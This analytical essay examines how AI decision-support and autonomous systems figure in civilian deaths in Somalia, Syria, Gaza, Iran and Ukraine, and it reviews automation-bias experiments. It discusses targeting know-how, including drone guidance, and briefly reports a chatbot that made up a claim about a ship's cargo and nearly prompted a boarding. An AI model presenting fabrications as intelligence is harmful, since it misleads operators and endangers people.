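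The Intercept is right that there is no evidence here that AI made strikes more accurate, but the Somali figures aren't good evidence that it made each strike less accurate either. The headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is true, but it could easily lead a reader to blame the software for more than the figures support.

The death counts are uncertain too. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of air strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade: a woman and a child who died in April 2018. But the command's internal documents listed seven reports of American and allied attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. Airwars' figures are probably closer to the truth, but according to an analysis of its 2023 data published on Hiiraan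 Online, its broad criteria may lead it to count strikes by other forces as American. If such mistakes became more common after 2017, they would exaggerate the rise in strikes.

It has since become harder to check, because in 2025 the command stopped publishing estimates of casualties and assessments of civilian harm. The command had announced at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the start of December (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

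### The vehicle at Barisha

Maven's effect is easier to see in an October 2019 strike in Syria, which Manson's book was the first to link to the system. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from their work at an olive press.

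Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the three men. Barakat lost his right arm, and both of his friends died. The military later rejected his claim for the harm and never released the results of a second review.

Nothing in Shabibi's account suggests that the software classified the men as fighters. It correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander then had to decide why it was there during a dangerous raid, much like the officer on the ground in Uruzgan. If nobody had noticed the vehicle, the men would probably have got home, since going unnoticed can protect civilians as well as restraint can.

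A vehicle near a raid can also bring fighters, and then detecting it could save the soldiers' lives. But the commander lacked information about who was in this one. Better detection without better identification gives people more chances to kill, and they will get some of these decisions wrong even if they are no more willing to kill than before.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Unlike the software at Barisha, which picked out a vehicle, the Israeli system Lavender scored people. The news site +972 Magazine described it in April 2024 from interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. Another system, Gospel, proposed buildings to attack.

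The officers also described how the military had used the list in the first weeks of the war:

- Staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 10% of them wrong, after which the military approved the list for general use.
- An officer often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.
- Commanders would accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in order to kill one junior militant. For a senior commander they had several times accepted more than 100.

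If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. The 10% is a share of the people marked, while the false-alarm rate is the share of non-militants who were wrongly marked. If Gaza had about half a million adult men, and nearly all the names were men's, that rate would be less than 1% among those men. When few people in a population are militants, a system can look very accurate across the whole population and still put thousands of the wrong people on a list.

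If the sample had 300 names, the true number of wrong names could, by chance alone, have been anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. A bigger problem is that the check tested whether someone was connected with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. Someone who works for a government ministry is normally a civilian under the law of war. The officers told +972 that when commanders defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to list police officers and civil defence workers. The list grew because people had changed the definition of a target, and making the software more accurate at finding "operatives" would not have protected a policeman who fit that definition.

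At 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes each, the review would take more than two years of eight-hour days. Checking that the target is a man would exclude a woman whom the program had marked by mistake, but not a male teacher who had the same name as a fighter. This approval step therefore added very little of the friction that improves discrimination.

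Most of the danger to civilians seems to have come from the number of bystander deaths commanders were willing to accept, rather than from the software misidentifying people as militants. With 10% of names wrong, ten strikes would on average target one person who was not a militant. The rule for junior militants reportedly allowed 150 to 200 bystander deaths over ten strikes. The real number must usually have been far lower, but even one bystander killed per strike would mean ten bystander deaths for every misidentified target.

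The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine every target independently. The disagreement is partly about words, because a database that combines evidence about a person can serve much the same purpose as a score. It is also about whether officers examined each target independently or only glanced at each name. A written order to examine every target is weak evidence that busy officers did so, and six anonymous officers may not have known how every unit worked.

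Kahn and colleagues largely side with the military on this point. Citing Elizabeth Dwoskin's 2024 account in the Washington Post, they say that early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to its rules of engagement, meaning the levels of confidence its commanders accepted. That would make the software less of a cause, but the strikes would be no more discriminate. If commanders accepted a 10% error rate, an officer who spent an hour on each name but applied that standard would still approve many of the wrong people.

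In both accounts, people chose the important settings, as they did with the rule about clothing that Renic and Schwarz describe in Vietnam. Computers probably had little to do with the commanders' willingness to kill civilians after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. But a rule that accepts 15 civilian deaths for a junior militant does limited damage if the military can find only a few hundred of them, and commanders with a list of tens of thousands could apply it again and again.

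### The pace of strikes on Iran

The United States opened its war against Iran on 28 February 2026 by hitting more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Newser, summarizing New York Times reporting, put the total at more than 5,500 in March. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the total eventually reached 13,500 strikes and that Maven supported almost all of them.

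Maven sped up the work between receiving information and choosing a target. Kahn and colleagues say commanders got in minutes what had previously taken hours or days. The system also worked with Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. Claude helped intelligence officers identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026). Officials said people approved every target.

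The software very likely increased the number of strikes the military could make in a day. Its effect on the error rate is much harder to determine, because there were almost no strikes without it to use as a comparison. The Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation that reviewed this war and five other conflicts, believes the speed has harmed civilians. In its report, *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) write that AI produces targets faster than people can validate them. This is very plausible for a day with 1,000 strikes, but we can't tell from the speed of approval alone how many approvals were wrong.

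Even rare errors add up at this scale. Suppose one record in 500 described a military site that had since become something else, and nobody had noticed. A list of 1,000 targets would include two such sites, and a list of 13,500 would include 27. An air force that took a month over its first 1,000 targets would start with the same two bad records but have more time to find them.

### The school in Minab

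One of the targets on the first day was the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The article summarises a Bloomberg investigation, for which officials described an unreleased internal Pentagon review.

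The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had been part of the base until it was fenced off and converted, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Many of its pupils came from families with ties to the Guard, but they were still civilians. The missiles were precise, but such precision helps civilians only if the people choosing the buildings know what is in them. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* found that a health clinic and other nearby buildings had also been hit.

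People have blamed the deaths on the software, the data and the approval process. Each explanation would require a different remedy, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**Old data** is by far the best-supported explanation. American databases had listed the compound as a military site for years, but the walls and separate entrances that cut the school off from the base seem to have been finished by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the remarks never reached the people who planned the strike.

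There is little evidence that Maven malfunctioned. The system received the site labelled as military and recommended it as a target for the first day. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but the known facts fit its account.

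Torpey mentions a different incident that was a software error in the ordinary sense. A special operations analyst used a chatbot, which made up a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded the ship. The false claim in Minab came from a human record, which the machine passed on.

The evidence that approval was hurried is fairly strong, though much of it comes from unnamed officials. They told Bloomberg that the pace of the opening attack reduced the time for further confirmation. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about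 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any of these teams reviewed the site.

The hurry was largely avoidable. If comparing a listed site with a recent satellite image and a public map takes half an hour, checking 1,000 sites takes 500 hours. The old team of ten could have done this in just over six eight-hour days, and the one person who remained would have needed about two months. The analysts were not under Iranian fire when they compiled the list, and the compound had been in the database for years, so there was time to check it, unlike when a Patriot crew has a minute to decide.

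Officials also told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag old records and contradictions. It is not clear why they expected this. This differs from the usual picture of automation bias because staff apparently never looked for contrary evidence. They took the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong. Someone reading an undated paper file might have asked how old it was.

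Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more imagery and public information than people can. That is a reasonable argument about what software could do. Palantir has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some. If these features work, automation would be adding friction instead of removing it. But this is weak evidence about the system the military had in February, which did not perform that check, although some of its users believed it did.

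Strikes based on outdated data have killed people even when AI was not involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after analysts got the location of a Yugoslav arms agency wrong, and the databases that might have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. The school could therefore have been hit in a slower war in 2026 too, but commanders would have had more time to act on the warnings about old intelligence.

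The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds in September to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, the failure to check "went beyond mere negligence" because the Americans knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The finding concerns willingness to fire as well as recognition of targets, since people who know of such a risk and fire anyway have set a very low threshold for firing. Washington has not accepted responsibility. Trump initially blamed Iran, and a senior official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. The mission's charge was recklessness, not a plan to kill children, so the official's statement doesn't answer it even if it is true.

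### Approval rules in Washington and London

In March, three weeks after the school strike, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the defence secretary that month to ask what part AI had played in the Minab strike, and the Pentagon had still not answered publicly in September. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions involving AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

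The witnesses have a strong case. A law that only required a person to approve each target would have changed nothing in Minab, because people did approve the targets. It would not have saved Barakat's friends either, because a commander ordered that attack. An effective rule would have to say what the person must check and give them enough time to check it. For instance, it could require an image of every building taken in the past few months, or forbid commanders to attack more sites in a day than their staff can review. Both requirements would reduce the attacker's advantage of surprise and let some lawful targets escape.

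Senators have begun trying to restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome action by Congress but see important gaps in the protection of civilians. Hudson wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account whenever a strike causes grave civilian harm. This could have worked in Iran, where some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. It could not have saved the children there, but it might have led someone to look for other old records before the next 12,000 strikes. A pause could also stop strikes that protect people, as the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot could have done in 2003. An exception for immediate defence would solve part of this problem, but the strike teams in Uruzgan and Kabul also believed they were defending troops.

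A treaty on autonomous weapons probably wouldn't cover computer-generated target lists. In November, governments meeting at the United Nations were deciding whether to begin negotiating one, but the definition under discussion covers only systems that both select a target and attack it. Maven falls outside that definition because it recommends targets but doesn't carry out the attack.

Since 2022, the British government's position has been that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need human involvement appropriate to the context. This gives commanders a lot of discretion, and one who is short of time might consider 20 seconds appropriate. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the London charity Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties under the country's new plans for autonomous targeting. It also criticises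 the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry could not know how often officers approved the wrong targets, even if it required an officer to approve every one.

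## Piloted and self-guiding drones in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Russia and Ukraine have both used first-person-view (FPV) drones in enormous numbers, and both have tested drones that reportedly choose their own targets. An FPV pilot watches the target live and can steer the drone away until the last moment, whereas the officers who approved targets in Iran worked from records, some of them years out of date. If outdated information and remote approval were the main causes of wrongful deaths, FPV drones should be among the safest weapons for civilians.

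### What the pilot sees

An FPV drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that carries an explosive and blows up on impact. The pilot sits some kilometres away, often within reach of enemy weapons, and steers with a hand controller while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's nose.

The pilot's video is better for flying than for identifying people. Suppose the picture is 720 pixels wide and covers 120 degrees, and the drone flies at 25 metres a second. A standing adult is three or four pixels tall from 100 metres away, four seconds before impact, and about 18 pixels tall from 20 metres, with less than a second left. The radio signal also tends to weaken as the drone drops behind trees and buildings, so the picture may turn to static just before impact.

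The pilot therefore often needs to identify the target before the final dive. Crews commonly do this with a second drone that hovers overhead with a zoom lens. Some hovering drones also drop grenades, which gives their pilots much longer to look. Both armies also fly drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them. Nobody can jam the fibre, and it carries a clear picture until impact.

### When the radio link fails

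When jamming blocks the radio link, a drone that depends on its pilot usually crashes or misses. Engineers on both sides have responded by adding small computers that can finish the flight without the pilot.

With lock-on guidance, the pilot marks an object on the screen while the link still works. The software then searches each new frame for whatever most resembles that object and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. The pilot still chooses the target, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is gone. A drone that locks on from 500 metres at 25 metres per second flies for another 20 seconds, long enough for someone to get out of a vehicle and surrender.

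Other software chooses the target itself. Its developers train it to recognise certain kinds of object, such as trucks. In flight, it scores each possible match and attacks one that scores above a cut-off a person set before launch. The categories matter at least as much as the cut-off. If the only category for people is "person", a soldier and a farmer can get the same score, in which case no cut-off can separate them.

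Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, says that armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only for lock-on. Lock-on makes more attacks succeed, including attacks on civilians that a jammer would have stopped, but it doesn't improve anyone's judgment about whom to attack.

### The attacks around Kherson

Kherson lies on the right bank of the Dnipro River, across from Russian forces. In May 2025 the UN-appointed Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone attacks there amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. UN Geneva (2025) reports that the attacks had struck the city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of the river since July 2024. They had killed roughly 150 civilians, according to JURIST's *UN investigators*.

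The commission later found the same pattern in three regions, along more than 300 kilometres of the right bank (UN Ukraine, *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure*, 2025). In October 2025 it also found forcible transfer, because it judged that the attacks were meant to drive people from their homes (UN News, 2025).

From February 2022 to April 2025, the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine verified that short-range drones had killed 395 civilians and injured 2,635, according to Global Issues' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Kherson region had 179 of the deaths and 1,481 of the injuries, which Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas* puts at 62% of the casualties in Ukrainian-held territory.

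The monthly toll has since risen well above the level of April 2025, which was a record at the time.

| Month | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 42 | 283 |
| May 2026 | 64 | 539 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 |

The figures for the first three months come from The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*, Global Issues' *Ukraine civilian casualty toll in May highest in four years* (2026) and Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*. The October figures come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's own summary, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Total casualties in July 2026 were two and a half times those of April 2025. The number of drones in the air may have grown by more or less than that, so the counts don't show whether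 each flight became more dangerous to civilians.

Ukrainian drones have probably killed civilians too. About 11% of the civilian casualties up to April 2025 (61 killed and 282 injured) were in Russian-occupied territory. The monitors can't enter that territory and haven't been able to verify most of the incidents Russia alleges, so the true share may be higher.

### Why mistakes don't explain Kherson

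A pilot looking at a few pixels could easily mistake a civilian for a soldier, and some of the people in these counts probably died that way. But the attacks kept following the same method, which the commission took as a sign of planning and direction (Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *UN Commission concludes that Russian armed forces’ drone attacks against civilians* (2025)). Besides using casualty figures, the commission carried out 91 interviews, including some with victims and local officials, and examined more than 600 Telegram posts and more than 300 videos, according to The Kyiv Independent.

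Pilots chased people, which is the best evidence that they could see whom they were hitting. Humanity & Inclusion's *Report on the use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (2026) cites UN findings that drones "pursued victims in real time", with aid workers and people with disabilities among the casualties. In July 2026 Danielle Bell of the monitoring mission said that many people who had fled the front described feeling hunted while they shopped, cycled or walked their dogs (UN Ukraine). A pilot has to keep watching a person to chase them, so if these attacks were mistakes, the longer look should have prevented many of them.

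Russia denies targeting civilians, and the commission didn't interview the pilots. Its evidence can't show what share of all the casualties were deliberate, but it makes error a very poor explanation for the overall pattern.

These pilots had a live picture, direct control and, during a chase, time to think. They could tell civilians from combatants well, and some used that ability to find civilians. Their d′ would understate this ability, as it does for soldiers who kill civilians in revenge. A sharper camera would not have helped the victims and might have made them easier to find.

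Kherson is also evidence against the idea that seeing a victim protects the victim. The pilots saw far more than an artillery crew does, and they chased people who posed no threat to them. If the commission is right that this was state policy, the pilots also had an authority behind them, as did the teachers in Milgram's experiments who obeyed even with the learner in the room.

A local cease-fire in autumn 2026 showed how quickly orders could reduce the harm. The two sides stopped fighting around Oleshky, an occupied town across the river from Kherson, so that residents could leave. During the cease-fire, the monitors documented no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in Kherson region. The cease-fire ended overnight on 2 November. Over the next few days, Russian attacks injured ten people and then killed one, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure 19 across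 Ukraine over past day* (2026).

This shows that commanders could stop their pilots. It doesn't prove that the earlier deaths were deliberate, since a cease-fire also protects civilians whom soldiers would have hit by accident. Mines went on causing civilian casualties throughout, because nobody can send a cease-fire order to a mine or any other autonomous weapon without a radio link.

### Surrendering to a drone

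In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier in a trench signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines while Russian forces fired at him. The Wall Street Journal reported this in June. Ukraine's military had already published instructions for surrendering to drones, and other Russian soldiers have since surrendered this way.

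Before the soldier signalled his surrender, he was a lawful target, and sparing him would have been pure restraint. Afterwards the law protected him, so the crew also had to notice that his status had changed. This kind of discrimination is difficult because the man looks the same and may still have a rifle beside him.

The crew could accept his surrender because their drone could hover, which gave them time to read his gestures. They also had a way to answer him and somewhere to send him, and they could check that he meant it by seeing whether he followed. They lost nothing by waiting. Russia and Ukraine exchange prisoners, which makes prisoners useful, so the decision to spare him need not have depended on pity.

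An FPV pilot in the final dive has almost none of this. He can turn away if he sees raised hands in time, but the battery will soon run out, and landing an armed drone is dangerous. He may therefore lose the drone if he spares someone. This makes what happened at Bakhmut weak evidence about FPV drones, which do much of the killing.

It is also unclear how often soldiers who try to surrender to drones survive. An army has good reason to publish videos of men who surrendered and lived, since they encourage others to surrender, and to hide videos of men who were killed after raising their hands. Without counts of both outcomes, nobody can say what share of pilots hold fire.

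No one appears to have done a study of this war's drone pilots comparable to Campo's interviews with 111 American crew members. Pilots have spoken to journalists, but armies can choose which ones do, and those still fighting may want to sound tough or humane. The videos from Kherson show what some Russian pilots were willing to film, but not how many of their colleagues avoided such missions.

Campo's results may not apply to FPV pilots in Ukraine. The crews he studied worked far from danger, with lawyers and commanders watching. An FPV pilot may attack several times in a day while the enemy is trying to find and kill him. Fear made the Dutch police officers quicker to shoot, and it could do the same to these pilots, although a pilot who loses a drone by waiting is in much less danger than an officer facing a gun.

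### Drones that choose targets

In the foreword to a November 2026 Norwegian Refugee Council report by McAvoy and colleagues, the council's head, Jan Egeland, mentions "at least one case" in which a drone with onboard AI apparently selected a target without human oversight. He doesn't name the case, but he may well mean an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian drone exploded near a gas station there and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

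Ukrainian investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, where the software was supposed to pick a final target. They say developers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of its target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

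The evidence that nobody was steering the drone is fairly strong. It was one of about six flying together, and none of them was transmitting. Meduza reports that wreckage from such drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The wreckage also contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia, which makes the Jetson Orin, confirmed from photographs that the computer was one.

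None of this proves that the software chose a target, because a drone following a preset route could leave the same traces. Tomahawk missiles have navigated by comparing the ground with stored images since the 1980s, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) points out. The crucial evidence is the computer's code, which Ukrainian experts say listed the kinds of object to attack. These experts work for one side in the war, and no independent expert appears to have confirmed their reading. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

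People chose a gas station, normally a civilian object, and the software was apparently meant to find the part of it that would burn. Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely right, the three died because the drone couldn't steer round a building, not because software mistook civilians for soldiers. The drone might have killed more people if it had worked. *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) links to the New York Times report with the statement that Russian drones are "deciding which humans to kill". That goes well beyond what investigators found, since the drone's reported targets were tanks of gas.

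A Ukrainian test in about mid-2024 is closer to that description, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications in "Terminator mode", searched for targets and attacked them. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially says it has no such weapons in service.

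No one watched the attacks. According to Tom's Hardware, crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the losses included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". There was heavy fighting in Chasiv Yar, so something else could have caused these losses. A developer also has a commercial interest in such a story. The story is still plausible, because the technology it requires was available by then.

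Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July that Ukraine was testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, though no one has reported deaths from them. In Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), Ukrainian soldiers said that people still decide whether to attack. Both accounts may be true if the tests are separate from ordinary operations.

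### Could the software recognise surrender?

Kokhanovskyy said of the Terminator drones, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If that is accurate, the software does not exclude people who are surrendering. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate would both be close to 100%, so it would have almost no sensitivity. Such a weapon discriminates only as well as the commander who decides where to send it, and only until someone in the area surrenders or is wounded.

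Engineers could probably do better. Software can recognise raised arms in a clear picture, and a rule against attacking anyone in that pose would be easy to write. The difficulty is getting a clear picture in time. In an image where a man is only 18 pixels tall, waving for help may look the same as throwing a grenade, and an FPV drone at that distance has less than a second before impact. A slower drone that circles first would have a better chance of telling them apart, but enemy soldiers would have longer to shoot it down.

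If raised arms always stop an attack, enemy soldiers who learn of the rule can raise their arms when they hear a drone and then pick up their rifles again. The Ukrainian crew solved this by making the surrendering soldier walk to them. A self-guiding drone would need a similar procedure and someone to take the prisoner, so commanders might find it simpler to leave the rule out.

Wounded soldiers are even harder to recognize. A camera may show blood or a missing limb, but often it will show only someone who isn't moving. Software could be programmed not to attack anyone lying still, but it would then also spare many soldiers who were taking cover. An army that wanted to avoid killing the wounded could accept that. A human pilot also has trouble telling the wounded from soldiers taking cover, but may have seen the soldier fall.

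A developer could test some of this without a war by flying unarmed drones at actors who fight, surrender or lie wounded. If the software held fire in every one of 300 varied surrenders, the developer could be 95% confident that its error rate in such conditions was below 1%. No developer appears to have published such a test. The ICRC's Laurent Gisel told Gault that governments should ban some kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict others. A published test would be a reasonable minimum before anyone used an autonomous weapon near people, though a test with actors in a field would not show how the weapon performs in smoke or against deception.

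The figures from combat are even sparser, too sparse to estimate either sensitivity or a threshold. For piloted drones, UN monitors count the civilians who were hit, but no public record counts the civilians whom pilots watched and left alone, or pairs such counts with the number of soldiers hit. For drones that choose their own targets, the available evidence is three civilian deaths in Zaporizhzhia and an unconfirmed claim about ten drones near Chasiv Yar. Nobody has published how many of these drones either side has launched.

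The records may get worse as fewer drones have pilots. The commission could build its case on Kherson partly because drones send video to a pilot, who can save and post it. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without transmitters may leave neither operator logs nor video. The unencrypted computer in Zaporizhzhia was a lucky exception. An army could store video on the drone, but the explosion would often destroy it, and transmitting it would give the enemy a signal to detect.

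## Experiments with machine advice and machine choice, 2022 to 2026

The counts missing from the war in Ukraine are much easier to get in an experiment. Several teams have studied decision-support systems by giving people advice and recording who takes it. In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the advice themselves or fixed the rule that produced it, so the results measure how people respond to a machine, not how accurate real targeting software is.

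### Random advice from a robot

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had 135 students fly twelve simulated drone missions each. On every mission the screen flashed eight aerial photographs of buildings, each for about two thirds of a second. A tick on a photograph meant enemy fighters were there, and a wavy line meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the student had to say which mark it had carried. After a humanoid robot gave its opinion, the student answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

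The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but the students didn't know that the researchers had programmed it to disagree on half of the missions, whatever the right answer was. The researchers had also shown the students pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They had warned the students that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths too, so never firing was not a safe choice.

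The researchers then repeated the experiment online with 423 American adults.

| | Students | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications right at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
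| Changed their identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |

The robot's appearance had little effect on how often people followed its advice. Students followed it about as often when the robot was projected on a wall as when it stood two metres away. Online participants changed 65.1% of the identifications that a box with cameras and a text display disagreed with, compared with 67.9% for the talking humanoid.

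This is a loss of sensitivity. If the students' mistakes were evenly split between enemies and civilians, their d′ was about 1.17 before the advice and 0.19 after the robot had disagreed. If they were right as often on the missions where the robot disagreed as on the others, the published percentages imply that they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they did keep some of what they knew. The online figures are harder to reconcile, because the 41.3% is lower than the 45% that would result if people had changed right and wrong answers equally often, yet in the researchers' model people who had been right changed less.

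Changing one's mind could be reasonable, since a student who is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right more often should give way whenever the two disagree. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task higher than their own, at 3.78 out of 5 against 2.85. They had little chance of finding out otherwise, because nobody told them the right answers. Their only clue was that the robot disagreed six times out of twelve, but a robot that was right 90% of the time would also have disagreed with these students at least six times in about one session in six.

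The harm also depends on the robot's advice being random. With that advice, the students ended up right on about 63% of all missions, down from 72% on their own. If they had deferred just as much to a robot that was right 90% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, they would have been right on about 86%. They would have matched their own 72% with a robot that was right about 66% of the time. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people defer to a machine they can't check, but whether this kills more civilians depends on how accurate the machine is.

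Participants still showed some reluctance to kill. When deciding whether to fire, those who had first identified enemies had about twice the odds of going against that identification as those who had first identified civilians. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that it may be harder for a faulty machine to persuade people to kill than to persuade them not to. In signal detection terms, participants seem to have kept a somewhat higher threshold for firing even while the robot greatly reduced their sensitivity, or ability to tell enemies from civilians.

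The participants were students and paid volunteers who knew that nobody would die. They had to remember a symbol, which is not much like recognising a fighter. The researchers acknowledge that the task bears no resemblance to military procedure, and recommend repeating the experiment with soldiers and police.

### Cadets and aircraft

Kahn and colleagues did test future soldiers, and their result is much more reassuring. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After seven or ten seconds, an adviser described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, drawn from Horowitz and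 Kahn's 2022 nine-country survey for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

The researchers looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where a person could see all three features and check the advice. The cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%.

These percentages are small partly because they are calculated from what seems to be every easier trial with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and the advice came from an AI in four of the nine versions of the experiment, so there should have been about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The published total is 516. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The cadets still do better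 by about the same ratio, but both groups look considerably more susceptible to wrong advice.

The figures for algorithm aversion have a worse problem. The published count shows cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of all trials and civilians in 45.1%. But only about half of the advice was correct, so both groups would have had to reject nearly nine tenths of the correct advice. It is much more likely that the count includes everyone who kept their answer, even people who had already given the answer the AI recommended.

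Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easier rounds, they had already given the right answer in about 200 of the roughly 258 trials with correct advice, leaving about 60 in which they could have rejected it. These counts can't support the paper's conclusion that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. *Beyond AI advice* avoids the problem by leaving out cases in which the person already agreed with the advice.

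The same correction makes the cadets look better in one respect. Someone who has already made the AI's mistake can't switch to it, so the fair measure is how often people gave up a right answer when the AI contradicted them. Based again on practice scores, the cadets did so about one time in ten and the civilians about one time in three. These estimates are rough because people may have done better or worse in the real rounds than in practice.

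It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues point to West Point's teaching about AI and high-stakes decisions. But the civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many of the right answers they gave up must have been guesses. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the model can't adjust for effort or for the three years between the two surveys, during which AI became much more familiar. The cadets had good reason to pay attention, because they were earning course credit and can expect to identify real targets one day. Comparing cadets who had taken the AI classes with those who hadn't would have been more informative.

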